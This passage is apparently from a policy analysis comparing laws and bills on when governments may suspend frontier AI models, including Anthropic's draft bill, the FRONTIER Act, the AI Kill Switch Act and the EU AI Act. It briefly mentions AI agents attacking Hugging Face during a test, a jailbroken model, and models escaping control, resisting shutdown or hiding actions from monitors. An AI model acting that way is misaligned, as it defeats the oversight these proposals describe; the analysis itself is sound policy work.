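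In May 2025, Trump ordered the corporation to stop funding the broadcasters NPR and PBS, which he accused of bias. Both sued, citing the clause. Before a court had ruled on the order, Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion of the corporation's funding, and the corporation began to close down. A law that bars the government from directing an organisation does not oblige Congress to keep funding it. Frontier developers depend far less on federal money than public broadcasters did, but the government could still threaten to cancel its contracts with a company such as Rowan.

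The Australian provision is the strongest of the three. A 2018 law lets the authorities order communications companies to help them investigate crime, including by building new capabilities. The prohibition applies to what a request or notice would do, so an official could not avoid it by omitting the word "weakness". An AI clause written this way would cover an export-control letter that made withdrawal unavoidable without mentioning it. The law also automatically cancels the offending part of a notice, so a company does not have to show that the official meant harm.

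No published court decision has yet tested the Australian limit. A likely reason is that the law makes it an offence to disclose most information about a notice. A company can ask for a technical expert and a retired judge to assess a proposed order to build a capability, but outsiders may never learn that this happened. The meaning of "systemic" is also open to argument. The limit covers a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, but not one that a company introduces selectively against a particular target. In AI, officials might similarly argue that switching off a safeguard for one agency leaves the model's general safety intact.

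### Similar clauses in AI bills

The Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, recommends that Congress bar the government from coercing AI providers to "ban, compel, or alter content" for partisan or ideological reasons, and that it give Americans a way to seek redress. The recommendation covers what models produce, but not when developers release them.

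The *JAWBONE Act* (2026), a pending U.S. Senate bill, would ban threats against AI developers, require a log of officials' messages and give developers a right to damages, though it too is mainly about content. It is named after jawboning, officials' use of informal pressure. Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced it on 11 June, the day before Lutnick's letter. It would forbid any federal agency, officer or employee to coerce a provider of an AI system into a "content action". Coercion includes merely implying that something unfavourable might happen. Courts could consider, among other things, whether the official stated that the message had no legal force and whether the company went against its own policies as a result.

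A person harmed by a violation could sue for compensation, legal costs and an injunction. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) explains that an injunction alone may be useless once the offending official has left office. If the government asked the court to dismiss a case early, the court could first allow about 30 days of limited evidence-gathering. That might have helped the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, who could not link particular messages to particular restrictions.

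The bill would probably not have covered the export-control letter. AEI's *The JAWBONE Act* summarises the ban as targeting coercion meant to add, alter or remove information, programming or generated speech, whereas Lutnick's stated purpose was to keep foreign military intelligence away from the models. Anthropic could point to another part of the definition, which includes limiting some users' interaction with an AI system. But the bill protects only expression that the First Amendment covers, and it is unsettled whether a model's output is speech. The bill also exempts lawful enforcement of federal law that does not violate the First Amendment, although the government would have to prove that the exemption applied.

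A second exemption, which matters for disputes like the Pentagon's, would still let officials direct a provider on matters "directly relating to the official use" of its system by their own agency. Rowan could not use the bill to resist a health agency's instruction to switch off a refusal for the agency's staff. The exemption less clearly covers a threat to make every other department drop Rowan, because that threat concerns other agencies' use.

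The log would record officials' messages to AI providers about expression on the providers' systems, but not classified information. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the two offices that asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, would run the portal that receives the records, so it would be keeping records of its own requests. It might also argue that a request about who gets a model, and when, is not about expression and does not belong in the log.

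Other proposals protect different people or restrain different governments. A bill from Rep. Harriet Hageman would let citizens sue federal employees who use AI to violate their right to free speech (*Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, 2026). Ball's draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025) would bar states from imposing certain new duties on developers for three years. It covers state rules on the development, training, evaluation and release of models in four areas, including pricing and discrimination. But the draft leaves other federal law alone, so Lutnick could have sent the same letter under it.

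The Great American AI Act would limit state laws on AI development for three years, but it would only provide for a study of jawboning, the informal pressure that officials put on private companies. The Cato Institute wants the act to restrict the federal powers that officials could use against developers, because "a decision by one government official can silence entire models".

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte, uses construction clauses to protect a government power rather than deny one. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer had a way to fix the problem. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary responsible for AI security but would not need that official's agreement.

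## A harm threshold and a single court: Anthropic's draft bill

A flat ban on government interference leaves officials with no lawful way to respond to a real emergency. Anthropic tried to provide one in a draft bill that specifies how dangerous a model must be before the government may stop it, and who must agree. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, after the company showed it to a few congressional offices. It is the closest thing so far to a statutory definition of when the government may interfere with a release. On 5 November Baker Botts still described it as an early, private draft, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced it since.

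Anthropic based the draft on a policy proposal it published in June. The proposed rules would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies the rules would cover.

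### From an evaluator's finding to a judge's order

The procedure begins with independent evaluators, which would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test each company's models and safety practices. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment is "not contingent" on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This condition would rule out a bonus for a clean report but would not stop a company from hiring a more lenient evaluator the following year. Evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

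An evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. An evaluator that notices the danger in the first week of a six-week assessment would therefore not have to report it until 72 hours after the assessment ends. Anthropic's June proposal had a better rule for a related duty. A developer's deadline for reporting an incident ran from when the developer discovered the incident or had facts that made one reasonably likely.

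Commerce could not suspend the model on its own, even if it agreed with the evaluator. It would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, and according to Hashim it would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, says the department would also have to explain why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. His comments appear in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

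The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. She could halt a model's development, its release or the developer's own use of it, for example in research. She would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objects that the draft does not tell her to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A judge who has found an imminent threat to more than 50 lives would be very unlikely to ignore that harm, but the omission gives the developer's lawyers an extra argument against an order.

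The rule against deference would protect developers considerably, because a judge would have to reach her own view of the danger and the alternatives. The D.C. Circuit had largely accepted Defense Secretary Hegseth's view of both. The judge would also have to settle a technical dispute about an AI model, perhaps within days, with experts on both sides. Any appeal would normally go to the D.C. Circuit.

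The last step makes this procedure exclusive, so no other federal "department, agency, or officer" could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

### What counts as dangerous enough

A model must meet every part of the threshold before a judge can stop it:

- The risk is both foreseeable and imminent.
- The possible harm is more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
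- The harm would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

Anthropic took the figures from California law, including SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI statute. But California uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for and disclose. If a danger falls just below the threshold in a disclosure law, the public learns less about it, whereas under Anthropic's draft no federal body could use this procedure to stop it.

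The bill's threshold sets a minimum size for the potential harm but doesn't specify how likely it must be. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* gives the example of a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage, which would be too little for Commerce to apply to the court. Suppose there is a 90% chance that criminals will use a model this week for a cyberattack that costs that much. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the cost, is $810 million, but Commerce could not apply. If another model has a 1% chance of enabling a $50 billion attack this week, the expected harm is only $500 million, yet Commerce could apply, provided the judge accepts that a 1% chance is a foreseeable risk.

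A high threshold makes some sense, because victims can sue over a $900 million loss and a large developer could probably pay, whereas nobody may be able to cover a loss of $50 billion. But a judge would have little guidance on the probability of harm, which is the question experts are most likely to dispute. The two measures of harm also appear to be separate, so an attack that would cost $900 million and seriously injure 40 people would fall below both thresholds.

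Some large harms fall outside the threshold because of their cause. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) gives the example of fraud carried out with AI. Even if such fraud cost $5 billion, Commerce could not act unless the fraud also involved a cyberattack or another listed cause.

The word "imminent" causes a different problem. A model might teach a small group how to make a dangerous virus that would still take them a year of laboratory work to produce. The harm would be likely and could far exceed 50 deaths. A judge might decide that the risk is not imminent because nobody will die for a year, or that it is imminent because withdrawing the model will achieve nothing once the group has the instructions.

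Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has compared the court procedure with how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. The federal workplace safety law has a more useful definition of imminent danger, which covers any danger that could kill or seriously hurt someone before ordinary enforcement procedures can remove it. In an AI law, the test could be whether stopping the model would no longer help after a delay. Judges would then have a reason to act in the virus case. The workplace law also applies when a single worker is in danger, and a judge can issue a short-term order before hearing from the employer.

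Mowshowitz argues that the threshold is too high, citing the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during a test, and it fell far short of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. He is probably right that a judge could not have stopped the model on those facts. But the threshold concerns the harm a model might do next, so Commerce could use a small attack as evidence of a larger one to come. Mowshowitz also says reporting such an incident should be mandatory. The draft seems to do this, since Cimino says it requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

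### Which kinds of interference the bar would stop

The bar on other officials works best against a direct order. If the director of the National Security Agency ordered Larch, the imaginary maker of factory software, to postpone launching its model, the order would be unlawful, however dangerous the director thought the model was. The president may not count as an "officer", but that would seldom matter, because he normally acts through departments the bar covers.

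The bar would not have applied when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, because this was a request and no official suspended anything. It would still have helped OpenAI a little, because the company could have replied that neither office had any power to stop the launch. How much that reply helped would have depended on what else officials could do to a company that refused.

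If Anthropic's Cimino is right about the draft bill, Commerce could still send another export-control letter like the one that took Fable 5 off the market on 12 June. In a reply to critics reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he wrote that the court procedure "doesn't replace" export controls or the government's other national security powers. Commerce is also the one department the draft allows to act. Business Today reports that it could not shut down a model unilaterally, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick had demanded licences, not a shutdown.

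This gap is surprising. In Hashim's view, Anthropic wrote the draft to shield itself from "a capricious executive branch" that had already singled it out. If so, Anthropic left out protection against the measure that had hurt it most directly. A court might read the bar more broadly than Cimino does and treat a licence requirement that nobody can meet as a suspension, but the bill would make that outcome more certain if it barred any measure that has the effect of a suspension.

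The bar also would not cover a procurement ban. After the Pentagon's designation, Anthropic could still develop Claude and sell it to other customers. The company might argue that removing Claude from every Pentagon system suspended its deployment there. The government would reply that a customer who stops using a product has not suspended its sale, and that seems the more natural reading. The bar would not help Rowan, the imaginary supplier to a health agency, if officials ordered it to remove a safeguard, because changing a model is not suspending it. For the same reason, the bar would not cover Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

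The draft would take more power from states than from Commerce. According to Hashim, Anthropic also wrote it to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz notes that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. Under the draft, they probably could not get that order on grounds of catastrophic risk. The draft would therefore protect developers well from state judges who had heard evidence from both sides, while leaving them poorly protected from Commerce officials using export controls.

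### What Anthropic had proposed in June

Anthropic had earlier been more open to direct government action. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter, that Dario Amodei wanted releases "blocked or reversed" if models did not meet high safety standards. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the same month, offered policymakers several ways to do this, which they could combine. The October draft settled most of the choices the framework had left open.

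| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a model | An unnamed agency, either directly or only through a lawsuit | A federal judge in Washington, only at Commerce's request |
| Grounds for stopping it | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk above the harm threshold |
| Emergencies | Options include a temporary measure that lapses unless a court upholds it, or a faster lawsuit | An application to the court |
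| Evaluators | Published standards, certified independence and possibly licences | Registration and self-certification |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The grounds for action changed the most. Under the June framework, if a developer had not published its risk report, or its evaluator had too little time or access, the agency could ban the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. An official can prove that a report is missing much more easily than that a catastrophe is imminent, and a developer can avoid the penalty by complying. One option in the framework would have let the agency act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of risk. That would have protected developers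 from an official's hunch while leaving the government a power it could realistically use.

The framework also included an optional rule of equal treatment. The agency would have to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and no developer could gain or lose for reasons unrelated to its model's evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. This rule would address favouritism more directly than a high harm threshold does, because a company could ask why a rival's similar model was still on sale. Baker Botts does not mention such a rule in its summary of the October draft.

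The framework suggested more for evaluators than the October rule on contingent pay. Developers could pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depended on one client, and the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to high-stakes cases. In the same document, Anthropic warned that companies might look for the least demanding evaluator. Four months later, it circulated a bill without licences or standards for evaluators. Bot Mutiny quotes the technology site TechCrunch as saying it was unclear how the new system would keep payment from influencing an evaluation.

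### The case against the draft, and for it

AI safety advocates attacked the draft within hours. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who had written with Dean Ball on regulating frontier developers, called it "astonishingly bad". Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry" and argued that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model.

Whether Calvin is right depends on the court. The draft would give Commerce a route to a federal judge that no current AI statute provides, although it would be difficult to use. State courts, which have general powers to order a company to stop endangering the public, could not use those powers to suspend a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin's argument is strong if state courts are the most likely to act, but much weaker if they would be reluctant to halt a frontier model anyway.

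Mowshowitz thinks Commerce should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. He notes that the government already did this with Fable 5, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion", and he would prefer a formal power with a quick challenge in court. A dangerous model may stay available during the hearing if a court must rule first, while a safe model may be off the market until the judge rules if officials can act first. With a three-day deadline for that ruling, Anthropic would have lost three days in June to a mistaken takedown instead of 18. The temporary measure in the June framework would have worked in much the same way, so Anthropic gave up an option that might have satisfied both sides.

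Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, viewed the draft more favorably. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes him as calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would let Commerce suspend a model on its own written finding. In the longer comment that Mowshowitz reprints, Bullock says the draft is weakest in its emergency power and in not letting Commerce write detailed rules. He adds that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit those two powers, because they are the ones a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse.

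This is the best argument for the draft. After the Pentagon's designation and the export-control letter, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. But distrust of the president does not explain every weakness in the draft. Bullock himself calls licensing for evaluators a bare minimum, since without it they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Commerce also could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so officials would need a new act of Congress to keep up with the technology.

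Other critics objected to Anthropic's authorship of the bill as much as to its text. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the company would be subject to its own bill. Mother Jones adds that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Mowshowitz concludes that the company is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about its ability to enforce rules against everyone.

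Companies often draft bills, lawmakers can judge the text on its merits, and Anthropic would be bound by the same duties as its rivals. Still, comparing the draft with the June framework supports the suspicion of self-interest. Where the framework had offered a choice between a stricter and a looser rule, Anthropic mostly chose the looser one. Exceptions include the judge's power over internal use, and Hashim credits the draft with better security rules than the FRONTIER Act. But Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier AI, pointed out that Anthropic had told Congress in June not to override state laws without a very strong federal one. He argued that, by that standard, the draft should not have overridden any state laws.

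### Anthropic's reply and the November outline

When Politico published the draft, a company spokesperson defended it as a set of "sensible policies". Cimino's reply a few days later was more conciliatory. He said Anthropic had written the draft because federal policymakers wanted to see its framework written as a bill, and that it did not contain everything the company hoped to see in law. He added that some members of Congress would not support a bill that put no limits on regulation.

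According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, his firmest promise was to rewrite the provisions on state law, which he called "not precise enough". He wanted to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the harm threshold, and said Anthropic was working on ways to prevent evaluator shopping. He committed to less on the court procedure. He defended a meaningful burden of proof as a guard against abuse, but accepted that it must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to.

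Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei published an essay with what he called an "early outline" of possible legislation. No revised text of the bill itself appears to have been published by early December. The outline differs from the October draft on several disputed points. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests, and federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. Evaluators would also work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees.

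Amodei would also let the government block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities had passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This test does not require an imminent catastrophe, so it could cover the model that teaches people to make a virus over the course of a year, and perhaps the one that threatens $900 million in damage, depending on the limits. Developers would have less freedom than under the October draft, but they could read the limits in advance, and an official who stopped a model would have to show that it had crossed one.

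The outline gives developers less assurance about who would make that decision. Neither InfoCom nor Common Dreams describes a role for a particular court or a bar on action by other departments. Without such provisions, a developer could meet every published limit and still receive a letter from an official applying a different law.

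## Laws and bills that let an agency stop a model

Amodei's November outline would let the government block a model that had exceeded published limits. The European Commission can already take models off the market, and several bills in Congress would give an American agency a similar power. Under this approach, the legislature names an agency and the conditions under which it may intervene, rather than denying officials a power, and the developer keeps every other decision. This protects a developer only if no other official can stop a model by other means. If other departments keep their own powers, the developer has one more agency to satisfy.

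### The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those that break it since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must assess and reduce large-scale dangers, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights.

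The Commission acts through its AI Office and can intervene in stages. Article 91 lets it ask a developer for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false answers. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. The developer must give the testers access to the model, including its source code if necessary. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, typically after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

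The Act calls these instructions requests, but unlike with the White House's request to OpenAI, a company can be fined for not complying. Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can tell a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can have a model restricted or withdrawn without such a finding, as long as the measure is necessary and appropriate, and the article sets no expiry date for it. The general EU principle of proportionality limits this power somewhat, because a court would expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure would not be enough.

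Before ordering Larch's factory model off the European market, the Commission would normally have to give the company at least ten working days to respond, though it could skip that step in an emergency. Larch would then have two months to ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the order, and could appeal from there to the Court of Justice on points of law. The model would stay off the market in the meantime unless a judge suspended the order. EU judges can set a fine at whatever level they think right, but they usually defer somewhat to the Commission's technical judgements about risk.

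Larch could also settle. If it offered commitments that dealt with a systemic risk, the Commission could make them binding and close the case. Commerce similarly accepted promises from Anthropic in June, but Larch would be negotiating under a procedure published in advance.

Article 88 of the EU AI Act makes the European Commission the only enforcer of the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a developer does not face 27 national regulators applying them differently. Other authorities can still restrict a model under other laws. In 2023, before the Act existed, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month after the country's data protection authority issued an order under privacy law. The authority still has that power, and national security remains a matter for the member states.

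### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give the US Commerce Secretary a comparable power and specify its timing in much more detail. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of its revenue.

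The bill sets the same harm threshold as Anthropic's draft, but the harm must come from a single incident. Its list of causes is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as theft or extortion by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A model that by itself defrauded people of $5 billion could therefore qualify if a court treated the fraud as one incident. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", which does not settle whether a danger a year away counts.

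The secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. He would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he found in writing that the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would take effect on delivery and last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. He would have to disclose the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, but he or an official he chose would review his decision.

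To keep the model off the market for longer, the official would have to issue a final order with a full written statement of facts and reasons. The order would last 90 days, and he could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. He would have to lift it once the developer had met its conditions or the danger had passed. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance could bring up to 10 years in prison.

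A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, and then in the D.C. Circuit. The court could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. This standard gives the secretary much more latitude than Anthropic's draft, under which a judge would decide the matter afresh. Before a final order was issued, a court could review the provisional one only on a claim that the law itself violated the Constitution.

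If the bill had been law on 12 June, Lutnick could have kept Fable 5 off the market until 27 July without facing an ordinary court challenge. The actual shutdown lasted 18 days. If he had then let the provisional order lapse, a court might never have ruled on whether the evidence justified it. The public might not have seen the order, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. Congressional committees would have received a copy within three days.

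In other ways, the bill would have been better for Anthropic. It would have required Lutnick to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", explain what would end the order and identify any fix that would make the model acceptable. His June letter gave no details of the security concern. He might also have struggled to make the required finding, because the bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic's tests suggested that several less capable models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done.

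### An exclusive channel that depends on the reason given

Much of the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is stronger than the one in Anthropic's draft. It names the president as well as departments and their employees. It covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of suspending, restricting or placing conditions on a model, so officials could not avoid it by calling a measure a licence requirement. Another law would authorise such an action only if it expressly mentioned this section, so officials could not rely on an older statute such as the export-control law. A developer could ask a court for an injunction against an action taken outside the Act's procedure, but a customer such as Legion LegalTech could not.

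All this applies only when officials act, at least in substantial part, because they see an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) likewise describes the clause as exclusive for restrictions "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could still have cited foreign military intelligence, as he did on 12 June, and used export controls.

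The clause therefore perversely requires an official who believes a model is about to cause a catastrophe to make findings, hold a hearing if asked and accept time limits, while an official with a vaguer worry can use whatever other powers he has. Anthropic could argue that the Amazon jailbreak was the real reason for the letter, but it would need evidence of motive, which is as hard to find here as in a retaliation case. It would also have to show that officials thought the jailbreak threatened an imminent catastrophe.

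The clause does not cover the Pentagon's designation, because officials objected to what Claude would refuse to do. It would not help Rowan for the same reason. It also would have done little for OpenAI, because it makes an improper action unenforceable, and the request about GPT-5.6 was already legally unenforceable.

Congress could close much of the gap by extending the clause to any restriction that officials impose because of what a model can do or the harm it might cause. The clause would then have covered the June letter, but it would also stop Commerce from using export controls against genuine espionage. Congress could add an exception for espionage, but officials would then have a reason to present other worries as espionage.

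### Shutdown orders after an incident

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give a different department, Homeland Security, power over some of the same models. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a powerful AI system would have to maintain the technical ability to stop it. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a company to use that ability after a "covered incident", but would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

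An incident would qualify if a system's unintended behaviour killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage. It would also qualify, even if it caused no harm, if a system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hid something from a monitoring program, or pursued a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. A customer-service model that hid a single refund error from its monitoring software could meet the definition. The secretary's response would have to be "proportionate", so in that case the secretary would find it hard to justify a complete shutdown but might be able to justify an order to suspend some accounts.

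*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on an online forum, points out that the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report several kinds of incident that had harmed nobody, including loss of control of a model, but that the government could "still only act on large events". Under Lieu's bill, officials could also act on some small incidents.

On the other hand, the secretary could not act on a prediction. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the target as systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires that an incident has already occurred. If a model taught a group to make a virus, the secretary would probably have to wait until people had died. Incidents during structured testing don't count, so Amazon's report on Fable 5 would not have been enough. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*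 (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and a request not answered within five days would count as denied. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Neither step would automatically suspend the order. Defying an order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and does not require the secretary to lift one when the danger has passed, so a company that lost in court would remain bound until officials chose to lift the order.

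Lieu's bill contains no exclusivity clause, so Commerce could still send an export-control letter and the Pentagon could still designate a supplier. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, that act would bar Homeland Security from acting on an imminent catastrophic risk, because Lieu's bill does not mention the FRONTIER procedure. Homeland Security could argue that it was responding to a past incident, not a future risk. Before passing both bills, Congress would need to decide which department acts first.

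### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, spent part of the autumn negotiating a bill but have not published its text. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they were considering a "duty of care" that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under the proposal, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test a company's products.

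*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government could block certain releases and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The reports do not specify whether officials could block a release before a judge ruled or would need a judge's order first, as they would under Anthropic's draft. In mid-September, the senators were still discussing how much power the government should have and what role the courts should have.

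The duty of care could affect releases even if the secretary never blocked one. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". A secretary who can repeatedly demand proof of compliance with an undefined standard has much informal leverage over a company about to launch. Published rules on what proof is sufficient would reduce that leverage. The reports describe a provision to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks, but do not mention one to stop other federal departments from using theirs.

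### Compulsory vetting before launch

Both House bills would let a developer launch a model even if no one outside the company had judged it safe. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers this a critical gap in the FRONTIER Act. The bill would make the largest developers hire licensed evaluators, who would report at least every six months. But a developer could launch between reports, or despite a bad one, unless the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order.

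Sexton wants Congress to require an independent evaluation of every new frontier model before its release in the United States. A model that failed could not go on sale. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, as they did with Mythos 5. Either CAISI or licensed private evaluators could decide whether to release or block a model, and any decision would be temporary and reversible where possible.

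Sexton's case rests largely on the Fable shutdown. The order followed a report of one jailbreak to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests, rather than a systematic comparison of models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similar in capability, remained on sale. He doubts that customers can trust a government clearance if it might depend on a company's relationship with the White House. He answers the objection that vetting would give the government a veto over releases by saying that this is "already the status quo."

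Sexton acknowledges the drawbacks. New models appear every few months, while agencies such as the FDA can take years to decide. CAISI has a budget of about $15 million, and he thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. It is also part of the Commerce Department, so the White House could interfere with its decisions much as it did with Fable 5. Private evaluators would be further from political control, but the developers would pay them, and they would have more trouble getting classified information. Cato's fear that a licensing agency would favour the biggest companies applies to both versions.

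Compulsory vetting would also let officials delay a model by doing nothing, because the developer could not sell it until somebody approved it. Under an emergency power, the developer can sell its model until somebody issues an order. The official who wanted to delay Larch's launch would no longer need to mention an export licence, because he could delay it by not acting on the application.

A clearance might not have protected Fable 5 either, because Commerce was free to disregard the earlier government tests. Sexton is right that officials must be able to reverse a decision when new evidence appears. But a clearance would offer little protection unless the law specified who could reverse it and on what evidence, and bound every other department to the decision.

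### Testing without a veto

Congress could also make testing compulsory but let the developer decide whether to release a model. CAISI would have to test each frontier model by a fixed date. If it missed the date, it would lose its chance to comment and the developer could launch without the results. CAISI therefore could not block a release by delaying its tests.

American merger law sets a similar time limit. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but once it ends the companies may merge unless the government persuades a court to stop them. A similar law for AI would require testing and have a judge decide whether to stop a model in the rare cases where the results were alarming.

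Even without a veto, a bad report could hurt the developer by frightening customers and insurers, and it would give any department with other powers a reason to use them. The design would therefore protect independence only alongside a clause limiting those powers. CAISI would also need enough staff, since an overstretched office would miss deadlines and dangerous models could launch untested. Parts of the industry want the office to grow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint that a frontier developer published the day after Trump signed Order 14409. The blueprint would make CAISI the government's leading evaluator of frontier models.

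| Design | Who may stop a model, and on what finding | How long an order lasts | Maximum penalty | Court review | Only route to a suspension? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission, if a measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | General Court, then Court of Justice | Only for breaches of the Act's own rules on general-purpose models |
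| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | $10 million per violation per day; prison if wilful | Federal district court in Washington, once there is a final order | Yes, but only for action on that ground |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, after a covered incident | No fixed limit | $20 million a day | D.C. Circuit | No |
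| Senate draft | The government, if it judges a model unsafe | Not public | Not public | Federal court | Not public |
| Third Way's vetting | CAISI or licensed evaluators, if a model fails review | Temporary, length not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
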